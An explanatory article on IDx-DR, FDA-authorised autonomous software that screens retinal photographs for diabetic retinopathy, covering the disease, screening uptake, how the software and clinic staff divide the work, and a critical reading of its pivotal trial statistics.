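# Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening and the meaning of full diagnostic autonomy

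## What is diabetic retinopathy screening, and what does "autonomous" mean in it?

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, in people with diabetes. It often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so health services screen people with diabetes who have no eye symptoms. For most of the history of this screening, an eye specialist examined the retina directly or a trained grader read a photograph of it. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that reads retinal photographs in a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, with no physician reviewing the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reported the trial behind that decision and called IDx-DR the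 first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. It has since become a standard example of full autonomy in diagnosis.

### The disease, and why anyone looks for it early

Years of high blood sugar damage the small vessels that feed the retina. The American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026) describes the usual sequence. First, small bulges called microaneurysms form in the vessel walls. Then the vessels bleed and parts of the retina get too little blood. The retina can respond by growing new vessels, and doctors then call the disease proliferative. At this stage, sight is at risk from bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, or from retinal detachment, in which scar tissue pulls the retina off the back of the eye.

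Damaged vessels can also leak fluid into the macula, the small central area of the retina that people use for reading and recognising faces. The resulting swelling, called diabetic macular edema (DME), can appear at any stage of retinopathy, so an eye with few other signs of disease may still be at risk of vision loss.

According to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a magazine for retina specialists, 589 million adults had diabetes in 2024, and about 30% of them had retinopathy. Most of those with retinopathy are in no immediate danger. Eyewire's *Study finds significantly more adults living with diabetic retinopathy* reports estimates from a JAMA Ophthalmology study that 9.6 million people in the United States had retinopathy in 2021 (26.4% of those with diabetes) and 1.84 million (5.1%) had a form that threatened their vision.

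Treatment is effective, and laser treatment has the longest record. In the Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a large trial that the American Diabetes Association counts among the strongest evidence, laser burns across the retina cut the risk of severe vision loss from proliferative disease from 15.9% in untreated eyes to 6.4% in treated ones. Doctors now also inject drugs that block VEGF, a protein that makes vessels grow and leak. These injections are the first choice for most eyes in which swelling at the centre of the macula has impaired sight. Current treatments can improve vision as well as protect it.

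A person with sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy may notice no symptoms. People who wait for symptoms before seeking care often already have a haemorrhage or a retinal detachment when they arrive. *How early can we detect diabetic retinopathy?*, a review of retinal imaging, describes the results of treatment at that stage as unfavourable.

Doctors usually monitor retinopathy found early rather than treat it right away. Anti-VEGF injections given before the proliferative stage reduce later vessel growth and swelling, but trials have not shown better vision after two years, and few doctors give them that early. The main benefit of early detection is closer monitoring, with a specialist already involved when treatment becomes worthwhile.

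The American Diabetes Association advises a first eye examination at diagnosis for people with type 2 diabetes, who may have had high blood sugar for years without knowing it, and five years after onset for people with type 1. After that, the usual interval is a year, and anyone with retinopathy should be examined at least that often. The interval can be two years after one or more normal results if blood sugar is under control. The same guidance cites a population with well-managed type 2 diabetes in which significant retinopathy rarely developed within three years of a normal examination. England added a 24-month recall to its routine screening on 1 October 2023, according to the change log of its national standards, *Diabetic eye screening programme* (2024). Yearly examination is therefore a cautious default, and a person who skips a year may still be following the guidance.

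### How many people miss the examination

US estimates of the share of people with diabetes who do not get a yearly eye exam range from one-third to four-fifths, and much of the variation comes from differences in what each source counts.

The most favourable national figure comes from a federal household survey that relies on self-reports. *Increase the proportion of adults with diabetes*, a page of the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP), reports that in 2023, 66.0% of adults with diagnosed diabetes had had an eye examination in the past year, so about a third had not. According to ODPHP's notes on method, an older version of the survey asked when respondents last had an examination with dilated pupils. The version used since 2019 asks only about an eye examination by an optometrist, ophthalmologist or eye doctor, so a visit for new glasses would count.

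Insurance claims give a lower number. In *Neighborhood Socioeconomic Deprivation and Adherence to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Guidelines*, Borkar, Ford and colleagues (2026) followed over a million people with diabetes in fee-for-service Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. The yearly screening rate was 55.3% in 2016 and 51.7% in 2022. In the household survey, 74.9% of people aged 65 and over reported an examination in 2022. The gap of 23 percentage points, for roughly the same age group in the same year, is too large to quote either figure alone. Claims miss any examination that nobody billed to Medicare, and people tend to over-report examinations in surveys, so the true rate is probably between the two.

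US health plans also report eye exam rates. NCQA, which scores these plans, gives the 2022 rates in *Eye Exam for Patients with Diabetes* as 49% in one common type of commercial plan, 51.5% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 71.8% in one type of Medicare plan. These figures slightly overstate how many patients were examined that year, because the measure also counts patients who had a clear result the year before (Anthem, 2025).

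NACDD's *Improving Eye Care For People With Diabetes*, from an association of US public health officials, reports that 60% of adults with diabetes go without a yearly examination, and The Ophthalmologist puts adherence "as low as 20%". Both figures are worse than the national survey supports, and the 20% is better read as a minimum than as an average. A more defensible estimate is that between a third and a half of Americans with diabetes go unexamined in a given year.

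Screening rates among people with diabetes vary with insurance and neighbourhood. According to ODPHP, only 35.2% of uninsured adults under 65 reported an eye examination in 2023. Borkar and colleagues found that people in the most deprived neighbourhoods were 24% less likely to have a yearly screening than people in the least deprived. They were still 16% less likely after adjustment for demographics, other illness, the pandemic and local medical resources.

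### Specialists and graders

In the traditional examination, a specialist widens the pupil with drops (dilation) and looks at the retina through lenses. The drops leave the patient sensitive to bright light for a while, and the examination usually requires a separate appointment with another doctor. It is also less accurate than its reputation suggests. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients this way caught 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that a careful research grading found. The range is too wide to put much trust in any single figure, and Abràmoff's team, which included people from the company that makes IDx-DR, had reason to cite the low ones. Even so, the examination can't be treated as a gold standard. It does, however, cover more than retinopathy, including cataract and glaucoma, which also come earlier and more often in people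 with diabetes. The American Diabetes Association says that photographs do not replace a full examination.

The alternative is to take a fundus photograph, which is a colour photograph of the retina taken through the pupil, with or without dilating drops. The person operating the camera does not need to know how to interpret the image, because a trained grader does that elsewhere, usually after the patient has gone home.

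England's national screening service divides the work this way. According to the government's *Diabetic eye screening programme overview*, the patient reads letters on a chart, has drops in each eye and sits for the photographs. Up to three human graders, in a fixed hierarchy, then examine two 45-degree photographs of each eye. The programme started in 2003 and by 2017–18 was screening 2.2 million people a year, 82.7% of those it invited, according to Retinal Physician. *Digital eye screening for people with diabetes*, in Clinical Services Journal, reports that about four million people are now on its register.

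By 2009–10 diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades. Because this is a before-and-after comparison and diabetes care changed over the same years, we can't attribute all of the improvement to screening. But the review sensibly concludes that cameras do little without an organisation that invites people, checks the grading and arranges follow-up. The United States has no such national programme. American clinics that photograph retinas do so independently or through local schemes, so software that could give an answer on the spot had obvious appeal there.

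### Measuring the disease and the test

Researchers grade retinopathy on the ETDRS scale, named after the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a trial of laser treatment. Graders assign each eye a numbered level based on the damage they see in photographs. Roughly, levels 10 to 20 mean no retinopathy or mild retinopathy, levels 35 to 47 mean moderate retinopathy, and levels 53 and above mean more severe retinopathy. The numbers only rank severity, so level 40 does not mean twice as much damage as level 20.

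*More than mild diabetic retinopathy* (mtmDR), the finding that IDx-DR reports, means level 35 or higher, or DME, in at least one eye. The cut-off follows American ophthalmologists' guidance at the time, which advised that people without mtmDR come back in a year and that people with it be evaluated and considered for treatment.

Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, an independent assessment of the same patients that is treated as the truth. Abràmoff and colleagues used a reading centre in Wisconsin, whose graders examined four stereoscopic pairs of photographs per eye, taken by certified photographers. They added optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. The choice of standard affects the measured accuracy. OCT showed swelling at the centre of the macula in nineteen participants, and the graders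 had detected it in only six of them from photographs.

Four numbers then describe how a test performs against its standard. Take 100 imagined patients with diabetes, 20 of whom have mtmDR:

| | Has mtmDR | Does not have mtmDR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result: mtmDR detected | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Result: mtmDR not detected | 3 | 72 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 17 of 20, or 85%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Both are calculated down the table's columns and require knowing who has the disease, but a patient in the clinic knows only her result. If it is positive, her chance of having the disease is the *positive predictive value*, 17 in 25, or 68%. If it is negative, her chance of not having the disease is the *negative predictive value*,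 72 in 75, or 96%.

The imagined figures are close to those from the IDx-DR trial, in which the software flagged 173 of 198 people with mtmDR and cleared 556 of 621 without it. The trial recruited extra participants at higher risk. Among the other 500 participants whom the researchers could analyse, 97 had mtmDR, or about one in five.

Predictive values depend on how common the disease is, even when the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 5 of the 100 patients had mtmDR, the test would flag about 4 of them (0.85 × 5) and 9 or 10 patients without it (0.10 × 95). The positive predictive value would drop to about 31%, and the negative predictive value would rise to 99%. So a clinic whose patients have well-controlled diabetes will refer many more patients without mtmDR to the specialist for each real case than the trial results suggest. The table also leaves out patients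 whose photographs are too poor to read, since they get no disease result.

### Who makes the diagnostic decision

Screening software can be assistive or autonomous. *Assistive* software informs a clinician, for instance by marking suspicious spots on the photograph, and the clinician decides whether the patient has the disease. *Autonomous* software makes that decision without a clinician reviewing the images. Abràmoff and colleagues define autonomy as a use case that "removes the requirement for review by human experts". Under this definition, autonomy depends on how a clinic uses the software, so the same algorithm could be assistive in one clinic and autonomous in another.

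Some arrangements are partly autonomous and partly assistive. Retinal Physician describes a model that British researchers have evaluated for England, in which software replaces the first human grader. A person checks every photograph the software flags and a random 10% of those it clears, so nobody looks at the pictures for nine in ten of the patients it clears. By the definition above, the software is autonomous for those patients and assistive for everyone it flags. The review calls this arrangement triage and favours it.

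IDx-DR goes further, since its positive results also stand without review. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because a positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the eye again. Negative results depend most on the software being right. In the table above, 75 people go home after a negative result, and 3 of them have the disease.

IDx-DR makes the diagnosis on its own, but people do the rest of the work. A clinic's staff choose whom to screen, seat the patient at the camera, take the photographs and give eye drops if the pupils are too small. Afterwards, someone has to make the referral, the patient has to attend, and a doctor has to treat any disease. Published autonomy scales, which rank systems by how much they do without human control or review, differ in how many of these steps they take into account. IDx-DR is fully autonomous if autonomy depends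 only on who makes the diagnosis, but the software does a rather small share of all the work needed to save someone's sight.

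## What does the software decide, and what do people do before and after it?

A 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes might come to a primary care clinic for a routine blood sugar check. Her sight seems fine, and no doctor has told her she has retinopathy. Before she leaves, IDx-DR can report whether she has mtmDR. Digital Diagnostics, formerly called IDx, now sells the software as LumineticsCore. According to the company's product page, *LumineticsCore*, the analysis takes less than a minute. Whether the result is meaningful depends partly on the staff.

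### Choosing the patient

First, someone has to notice that a patient is due for screening. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023) describes how four US health centres did this. All the authors worked for Digital Diagnostics, so their view of how well the product fitted in deserves some caution, but they had little reason to misreport who did which job. Two centres searched their records for eligible patients and phoned them before the visit. At a third, staff went through the day's appointments each morning and ordered tests in advance. The fourth, a small group of independent practices, left the task to the medical assistant or nurse who took the patient's vital signs. At all four, a clinician who spotted an eligible patient during a consultation could also order the test.

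Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* limits the test to adults with diabetes who are aged 22 or over and have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It rules out pregnant patients and anyone who reports blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses can't correct. In the trial, Abràmoff and colleagues also excluded people with a history of retinal surgery, laser treatment or injections into the eye. Digital Diagnostics' patient leaflet, *Testing for Diabetic Retinopathy*, tells people with symptoms to see an eye doctor right away, so a screening test would only delay that visit.

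The software can't check any of this. According to a 2022 FDA summary, republished by Innolitics as *IDx-DR v2.3*, the analysis needs no information other than the photographs. If the woman has had floaters since the spring and nobody asks about them, the software will analyse her photographs like anyone else's, and after a negative result she might not be screened again for a year.

### Taking the photographs

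A medical assistant or nurse usually operates the camera. In the trial, clinic staff who had never photographed an eye did so after four hours of training. Each trainee also had to photograph ten people successfully before the trial, according to the FDA's summary of its 2018 decision in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The camera, a Topcon NW400, makes it feasible for beginners to take the images. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes it as fully automated and lists its price as $15,000 to $22,000.

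The operator takes two 45-degree photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one centred on the fovea, the middle of the macula.

These four pictures limit what the software can find. The reference photographs in the trial covered more than twice as much of the retina, so the software can miss disease further out. The pictures are also flat. A grader can see thickening of the macula in stereoscopic pairs, but in a single photograph the usual sign of swelling is exudates, the fatty deposits left by leaking vessels. Some eyes have swelling without exudates. Even so, the software flagged 16 of the 19 trial participants whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula, possibly because most of them had other signs of disease.

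A program on the clinic's computer sends the photographs over the internet to the company's server for analysis, then displays the result. Staff have to make sure that the photographs belong to the right patient, and IDx (2019), the company's manual for the European version, makes the user responsible for labelling them correctly. If two patients' photographs are swapped, each patient could be given the other's result, even if the software analyses both sets correctly.

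### Checking the image quality

The server runs two algorithms in turn, and the first checks whether the photographs are good enough to use. One of its detectors checks that the photographs show the right area of the retina, and other independent detectors check focus, colour balance and exposure. If the photographs fail, the operator learns whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. Imperfect photographs can pass if they are good enough for the second algorithm to rule mtmDR in or out.

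An operator can fix most of the faults that the European manual illustrates, such as eyelashes in the frame, a flash set too low, or a camera too close to the eye. A dirty lens leaves a mark in the same place in every picture, so the operator can tell that the mark isn't in the eye.

The quality algorithm also controls how long the examination goes on. In the trial, it worked like this:

1. The operator takes four photographs and submits them. If they fail, the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all.
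2. If the third attempt fails, the patient receives dilating drops (tropicamide). The operator waits until both pupils are at least 5 mm across or 30 minutes have passed.
3. The operator then has up to three more attempts.
4. If the last attempt fails, the final output is *insufficient quality*, and the patient gets no disease result.

Most trial participants did not need drops to widen their pupils. For patients who do need them because the software judges the image quality inadequate, the test takes longer and they leave with widened pupils. Staff carry out each step, but the algorithm determines when they can stop. Later versions give the operator more help. The FDA's 2021 record, in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes step-by-step on-screen instructions, and the 2022 version marks each photograph with a green tick or a red cross.

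### From four photographs to one result

Once the photographs pass, the diagnostic algorithm looks for the same signs an eye specialist would, using separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. Most of these detectors are *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), mathematical functions that compute an answer from the pixels of an image through a series of layers. According to the review *The application of artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy*, early layers pick out small local features, later ones shrink and combine them, and the last one produces a prediction.

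A CNN's rules come from training rather than being written by hand. In the training described by Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, the network starts with random settings and produces an answer for an image. The training program compares that answer with the known correct one and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for every image in the collection, many times over, until the network also does well on images not used in training.

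IDx's developers trained each CNN separately to find one kind of lesion in a small patch of a photograph, using more than a million patches in total. The microaneurysm detector instead uses an older technique that searches for a set of features at several sizes.

A second machine learning model, trained separately, then combines the outputs of all the detectors into one result for the patient. A few faint dots in one eye and widespread bleeding in both produce very different outputs, but the clinic receives only a yes or a no, so the system needs a threshold that divides positive results from negative ones. For the trial, the company set this threshold in advance and could not change it afterwards.

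People at the company set the threshold once for every patient the software will examine, and in doing so they choose which mistakes to accept. The European manual gives results at two settings from IDx's test of the software on its own validation images. At the more sensitive setting, the software caught all 261 cases of more than mild disease but wrongly flagged 474 of the 2,555 examinations without it. At the more specific setting, the percentages in the manual work out to about 146 false alarms, or roughly 330 fewer needless referrals, but also about 10 missed cases. The trial in clinics found lower sensitivity than these company figures, but any test of this kind involves the same trade-off.

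### One network or several

The best-known alternative design has no lesion detectors. Gulshan's team, most of whom worked at Google, trained a single type of network to judge the disease directly from the pixels. They started with 128,175 photographs that 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. The network had 22 million adjustable settings, and the researchers averaged the predictions of ten copies of it. For each photograph, it gave a number between 0 and 1 for moderate or worse retinopathy, another for signs of macular edema, and others for severe disease and image quality. The researchers did not program in what a haemorrhage looks like, but they thought the network had probably learned to recognise such lesions because the grades depend on them.

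Abràmoff and colleagues give two reasons for using separate detectors. The signs of retinopathy are the same in people of every race, so software that looks for those signs should be less prone to racial bias. The detectors also partly overlap, so a small disturbance in the image is less likely to change the result. The first argument is reasonable but incomplete. A haemorrhage may be the same lesion in every patient, but a detector has to find it in a photograph, and it learned to do that from a particular collection of photographs. The trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on IDx-DR's accuracy, which is reassuring. But it didn't compare IDx-DR with a single network on the same patients, so we can't tell whether the separate detectors explain that result.

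A better argument for separate detectors may be that their mistakes are easier to trace. In the trial, the software gave more false alarms in people under 65. Abràmoff's team thought the likely cause was a highly reflective membrane on the surface of younger retinas, which can look like exudates. The developers can work on that fault in the exudate detector. With a single network, they would first have to find out what in the picture had caused the error.

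One advantage of the single network is that it can use any pattern in the photograph that helps predict the grade, including patterns no specialist has named. The choice of design makes little visible difference in the clinic. The FDA's list of IDx-DR's outputs includes no map of lesions, so the clinician can't see from the result which signs led to it.

### Why the company could not change the software during the trial

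The system in the trial did not keep learning from each patient, although FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* defines this type of device as one with an "adaptive algorithm". An outside firm called CCR locked the system before the first patient enrolled, so nobody could alter it. CCR also held the images and results, maintained the system, and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

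The software was locked during the trial for two good reasons. A trial measures the accuracy of one particular program, and if the program changes halfway through, the result doesn't apply to either version. IDx was also paying for the trial and hoped to sell the product, so it had an obvious motive to adjust the software if early results looked poor. But a locked program can't learn from its errors. If it misclassifies a shiny retina as diseased, it will keep doing so until the company releases a new version.

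The company can update the software after the trial. It gave the FDA a protocol that sets out which changes are large enough to need a new 510(k), the application in which a company shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The 2022 version needed one because it had a new image-quality algorithm. The company tested that version on the old trial photographs. Sensitivity and specificity hardly changed, but the software gave a disease result for 809 of 850 participants, down from 819.

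That test was a sensible check, but it couldn't reproduce a real visit. The operators in the trial had stopped taking photographs when the old algorithm accepted them. If the new algorithm had been running, it would have rejected some of those photographs during the visit, and the operators might have taken better ones. The figure of 809 may therefore be a little pessimistic. The company separately asked people with no experience of the software to use the new version in a simulated clinic, and found they could take photographs of sufficient quality.

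### Three results and what the clinic should do with them

The software can return three results:

- *mtmDR detected*, with the instruction to refer the patient to an eye care professional.
- *mtmDR not detected*, with the instruction to screen again in 12 months.
- *Insufficient image quality*, which means that the software has not judged whether the patient has the disease.

Under the label warnings in the 2018 summary, a clinic should refer a patient with a positive result immediately and strongly encourage a patient with a negative result to be tested again at the appropriate time. If the software gives no result, the clinic should repeat the test at once or refer the patient. If it still gives no result after the drops, the patient should see an eye care provider, because the cause may be sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem such as cataract.

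A positive result can mean anything from moderate to proliferative retinopathy. The American ophthalmologists' guidance that Abràmoff and colleagues cite recommends more frequent follow-up for people with moderate disease and no macular edema, and evaluation right away for those with severe disease or macular edema. The European version of the software reports vision-threatening disease separately from moderate disease, but the US version does not, so whoever books the appointment in the US can't tell from the result whether the patient needs to be seen this week or could safely wait a month or two.

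A negative result is also easy to misread. It means that the software did not detect retinopathy worse than mild, so a patient with mild retinopathy should also get a negative result. The company's leaflet tells patients only that a negative result means "diabetic retinopathy was not detected". Some patients with early damage will go home believing that their retinas are healthy.

The leaflet also says that patients with a negative result do not need to see an eye care specialist "at this time". This advice is in tension with the FDA's reasoning about missed disease. The 2018 summary on Innolitics gives three reasons why a false negative is tolerable: retinopathy progresses slowly, the clinic will recommend another test, and patients should still see their eye doctor as usual to check for other conditions, which will reveal some of the missed cases. The first two reasons are sound as long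 as the patient comes back. The third is weak because the test exists largely for people who don't have yearly eye examinations. For them, the next real chance to catch a missed case is the next screening.

### After the result

Under IDx-DR's label, physicians should review the results and advise patients about referral. *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, in Retinal Physician, reported that no clinician has to interpret the image or the result. The physician reads a line of text and acts on it without checking the diagnosis. She can't change the result, but she can still refer a patient whose result is negative, and should do so if the patient has symptoms.

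Some of the centres that Goldstein and colleagues studied let the camera operator tell the patient the result, while others left it to the clinician. Since 2021, clinics have been able to hide the result on the operator's screen, which would suit those that want patients to hear bad news from a doctor. The result still appears in the final report.

If our imagined patient's result were positive, staff at these centres would book her specialist appointment before she left. Three of the four centres had no eye specialists of their own, so they had to make arrangements with outside practices before screening began. At least one centre employed a coordinator to follow up on referrals. The specialist, not the software, would decide whether the patient needed treatment.

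The table covers the whole process, using the FDA summaries and the roles that Goldstein and colleagues describe. Where these sources don't address a point, such as a patient's right to refuse a test, the table follows ordinary clinical practice.

| Step | Who performs it | Who can stop or override it | Does anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the patient and order the test | Clinician, or staff following a clinic rule | Clinician or patient | Staff may check eligibility; the software cannot |
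| Take four photographs | Trained staff member | Staff member or patient | The quality algorithm checks every set |
| Match the photographs to the patient | Staff member | Staff member | Only if the clinic has its own check |
| Judge the image quality | Software | Staff can retake the photographs or refer the patient, but cannot force a disease result | No routine human check |
| Give dilating drops | Clinic staff, when the software recommends it | Clinician or patient | The quality algorithm checks the new photographs |
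| Decide whether mtmDR is present | Software | Nobody can change the output, but a clinician can refer the patient anyway | A specialist examines patients with positive results if they attend; nobody routinely checks negative results |
| Tell the patient the result | Camera operator or clinician | Clinician | The label asks a physician to review the result, not the images |
| Refer after a positive or missing result | Clinician, nurse or referral coordinator | Clinician or patient | A coordinator, in clinics that have one |
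| Attend the specialist appointment | Patient | Patient | Clinic staff, if they follow up on referrals |
| Examine the eyes and decide on treatment | Eye specialist | Specialist or patient | Depends on the specialist's practice |
| Treat the disease | Eye specialist | Specialist or patient | The specialist, at follow-up visits |
| Screen again 12 months after a negative result | Clinic and patient | Clinician or patient | Only if the clinic tracks who is due |

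## What evidence persuaded the FDA to allow a result without physician review?

Nobody routinely looks at a patient's photographs after IDx-DR clears her, so the FDA needed to know how often the software is wrong on its own. Most of the evidence came from one trial, which IDx paid for and ran in ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017. A much smaller study tested whether the software gives the same person the same result each time. Both studies measured the quality of the software's results but did not follow patients to find out whether screening protected their sight.

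### How the trial worked

The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no eye symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Their median age was 59, 92.9% had type 2 diabetes, and half had lived with diabetes for 11 years or more. About 63% were white, 29% African American and 16% Hispanic. Only 12 people in the final analysis were Asian, so the trial gives almost no information about the software's accuracy in Asian patients.

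Each participant had two sets of pictures taken during one visit. First, a newly trained member of the clinic's staff took the photographs for the software. Then a professional photographer widened the participant's pupils, if the staff had not already done so, and used a different camera to take the wide stereoscopic photographs and the OCT scan for the reading centre in Wisconsin. Three readers there graded the photographs, and the majority decided. They did not know the software's results, and they read the scans without knowing what the photographs had shown.

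The software therefore had to work from a beginner's photographs while the graders worked from an expert's. This comparison is demanding but fair, because patients in a real clinic depend on the beginner. Abràmoff and colleagues cite it as one reason sensitivity was about ten percentage points below the 97% that an almost identical version reached in a laboratory test. In that test, the experts graded the same flat photographs that the software analysed, so disease that the photographs didn't show could not count as a miss.

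Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the procedures. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 of them, and the software returned no disease result for another 33. The main analysis covers the remaining 819.

### What the software caught and missed

The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with mtmDR (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). After a statistical adjustment the researchers had planned in advance, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%.

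The 25 missed cases were mostly mild. The software flagged everyone at level 43 or higher on the ETDRS scale, including all 16 people with proliferative disease. So everyone it missed was either near the bottom of the mtmDR range or had macular edema without advanced retinopathy. For people near the bottom of the range, a missed result mainly means they are monitored less often than they should be.

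The software is weaker at detecting macular edema. Of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula, it missed 3. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share it detects (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) is wide, from 60.4% to 96.6%. These misses matter because people with macular edema need evaluation right away.

They also affect one of the trial's most impressive figures. Abràmoff's team write that the software identified 97.6% of people who needed immediate evaluation. Their results section gives 37 of 38, or 97.4%, and counts only disease that graders could see in photographs. When the team added swelling found by OCT, the software identified 47 of 51, or 92.2%. All four people it missed must have had macular edema, because it flagged everyone with advanced retinopathy. The lower figure is more useful to a clinic because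 swelling can threaten sight even when it doesn't show in a photograph.

The main result is also based on photographs alone. The primary analysis counted participants as healthy if their only disease was swelling that showed on the scan but not in the photographs. Adding the scans reduced sensitivity from 87.2% to 85.9% and left specificity at 90.7%. The difference is small because only 42 of the 819 participants had macular edema by either method. In 2023 Digital Diagnostics amended the protocol to add a separate analysis of macular edema, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multi-center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*. That analysis includes only about 45 people from the same trial, so it can't remove much of the uncertainty.

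IDx used a second study to check whether the result depends on who takes the photographs. It brought back 24 trial participants, 12 with mtmDR and 12 without. Three operators using two cameras photographed each person ten times, with at least 15 minutes between sessions. The software rejected five of the 240 sets of photographs, all from one person. Each of 23 people got the same result from all of their accepted sets. The other person had nine negative results and one positive.

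This is good evidence that a different operator or a second camera of the same model rarely changes the result, but it doesn't show that the result is right. Software that misses a patient's disease once would probably miss it again, because it applies the same rules to nearly the same picture.

### What the "superiority endpoints" meant

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software exceeded "all pre-specified superiority endpoints", which they list as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. MedTech Dive and Healio's *Artificial intelligence zeroes in on DR* (2018) repeated the phrase. It is easy to misread, because the trial didn't show that the software was superior to doctors or that its true sensitivity was above 85%.

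The trial would succeed only if its data ruled out two disappointing possibilities, called *null hypotheses*: that the software's true sensitivity was below 75%, and that its true specificity was below 77.5%. For each one, the researchers accepted a 2.5% risk of ruling it out by mistake. In practice, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above 75% for sensitivity and above 77.5% for specificity.

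The *alternative hypotheses*, which researchers use to work out how many people they need, were 85% and 82.5%. Abràmoff's team calculated that 149 people with mtmDR and 682 without it would give at least an 85% chance of success if the software performed that well.

| | Null value to rule out | Alternative ("superiority endpoint") | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
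| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Both lower limits are above the null values, so the trial met its own criteria for success. The lower limit for specificity is also above 82.5%, which is more than the trial required. The sensitivity estimate is above 85%, but its lower limit is not. The software caught 173 of the 198 cases. By a standard calculation, it would have had to catch about 180 to put the lower limit above 85%.

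In its decision summary, the FDA called 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds" and compared them only with the point estimates, not with the confidence intervals. That is a legitimate choice, but it allows more uncertainty than the word "superiority" suggests. The data are consistent with a program that misses anywhere from one case in eleven to nearly one in five.

### High-risk recruits and missing grades

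Partway through the trial, the statistician began *enrichment*, the deliberate recruitment of people more likely to have the disease. The clinics looked for people with high fasting blood sugar or an HbA1c above 9%. (The HbA1c blood test reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months.) The statistician decided this without seeing the software's or the graders' results.

The trial needed enrichment to reach its planned 149 cases of mtmDR. Of the 819 people in the main analysis, 319 came through enrichment, and 101 of them had mtmDR. The other 500 included only 97 cases.

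Enrichment makes the trial a poor guide to how common mtmDR is. Abràmoff and colleagues put its prevalence at 23.8%, but the fraction they print beside that figure, 198 of 819, is 24.2%. More importantly, they call the sample representative, but nearly two in five participants were recruited through a search for high blood sugar, so the sample can't be representative of prevalence. The prevalence among the 500 ordinary recruits, about 19%, is a better guide to similar clinics.

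Enrichment could also have affected the accuracy figures. The researchers expected this for specificity and planned a correction, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%. They planned none for sensitivity, because the purpose of enrichment was to add more severe cases. The FDA's summary describes the 87.2% sensitivity as "corrected for enrichment", but the published paper used a Firth adjustment, which corrects for bias in small samples, not for enrichment. In a model this simple, the adjustment amounts to adding half a person to both the detected and missed cases, which gives 173.5 divided by 199, or 87.2%.

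The sensitivity figure still includes the high-risk recruits. If their disease was more advanced, it was probably easier to detect, and the software may catch a smaller share of cases in an ordinary clinic. The researchers found no significant link between HbA1c and sensitivity, which is evidence against a large effect, but with only 25 missed cases they could easily have overlooked a moderate one.

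The 40 people without a complete reference grading are another source of uncertainty. Abràmoff's team tested the worst case by assuming that the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, and specificity fell to 89.8%. The FDA's summary, whose text Innolitics reproduces, gives the same percentages for a different calculation, in which 35 people had no complete grading and all were assumed to have mtmDR. The FDA's version fits the numbers better, because if the software had been wrong about everyone in this group, each person it flagged would be a false alarm and specificity should have fallen further. Either way, the lower limit for sensitivity stays above 75%, so the trial would still have succeeded, but with an estimated sensitivity below 85%.

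### What a result means in a different clinic

The trial's own predictive values were 72.7% for a positive result (173 of 238) and 95.7% for a negative one (556 of 581). For a clinic with a different prevalence, the positive predictive value (PPV) follows from this formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all patients whom the software flags correctly, and the denominator adds those it flags by mistake. The table applies the trial's adjusted figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, to 1,000 patients with a disease result at three levels of prevalence.

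| Prevalence of mtmDR | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Correctly cleared | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.8% | 208 | 30 | 71 | 691 | 75% | 96% |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 84 | 816 | 51% | 98% |
| 5% | 44 | 6 | 88 | 862 | 33% | 99% |

At the trial's prevalence, three out of four positive results are correct, compared with about half at 10% prevalence and one in three at 5%. The clinic in the table's last row would send 132 people to a specialist to find 44 cases. The share of correct results falls because the referrals include fewer real cases but almost as many false alarms. The number of false alarms hardly changes because most patients in all three clinics don't have mtmDR.

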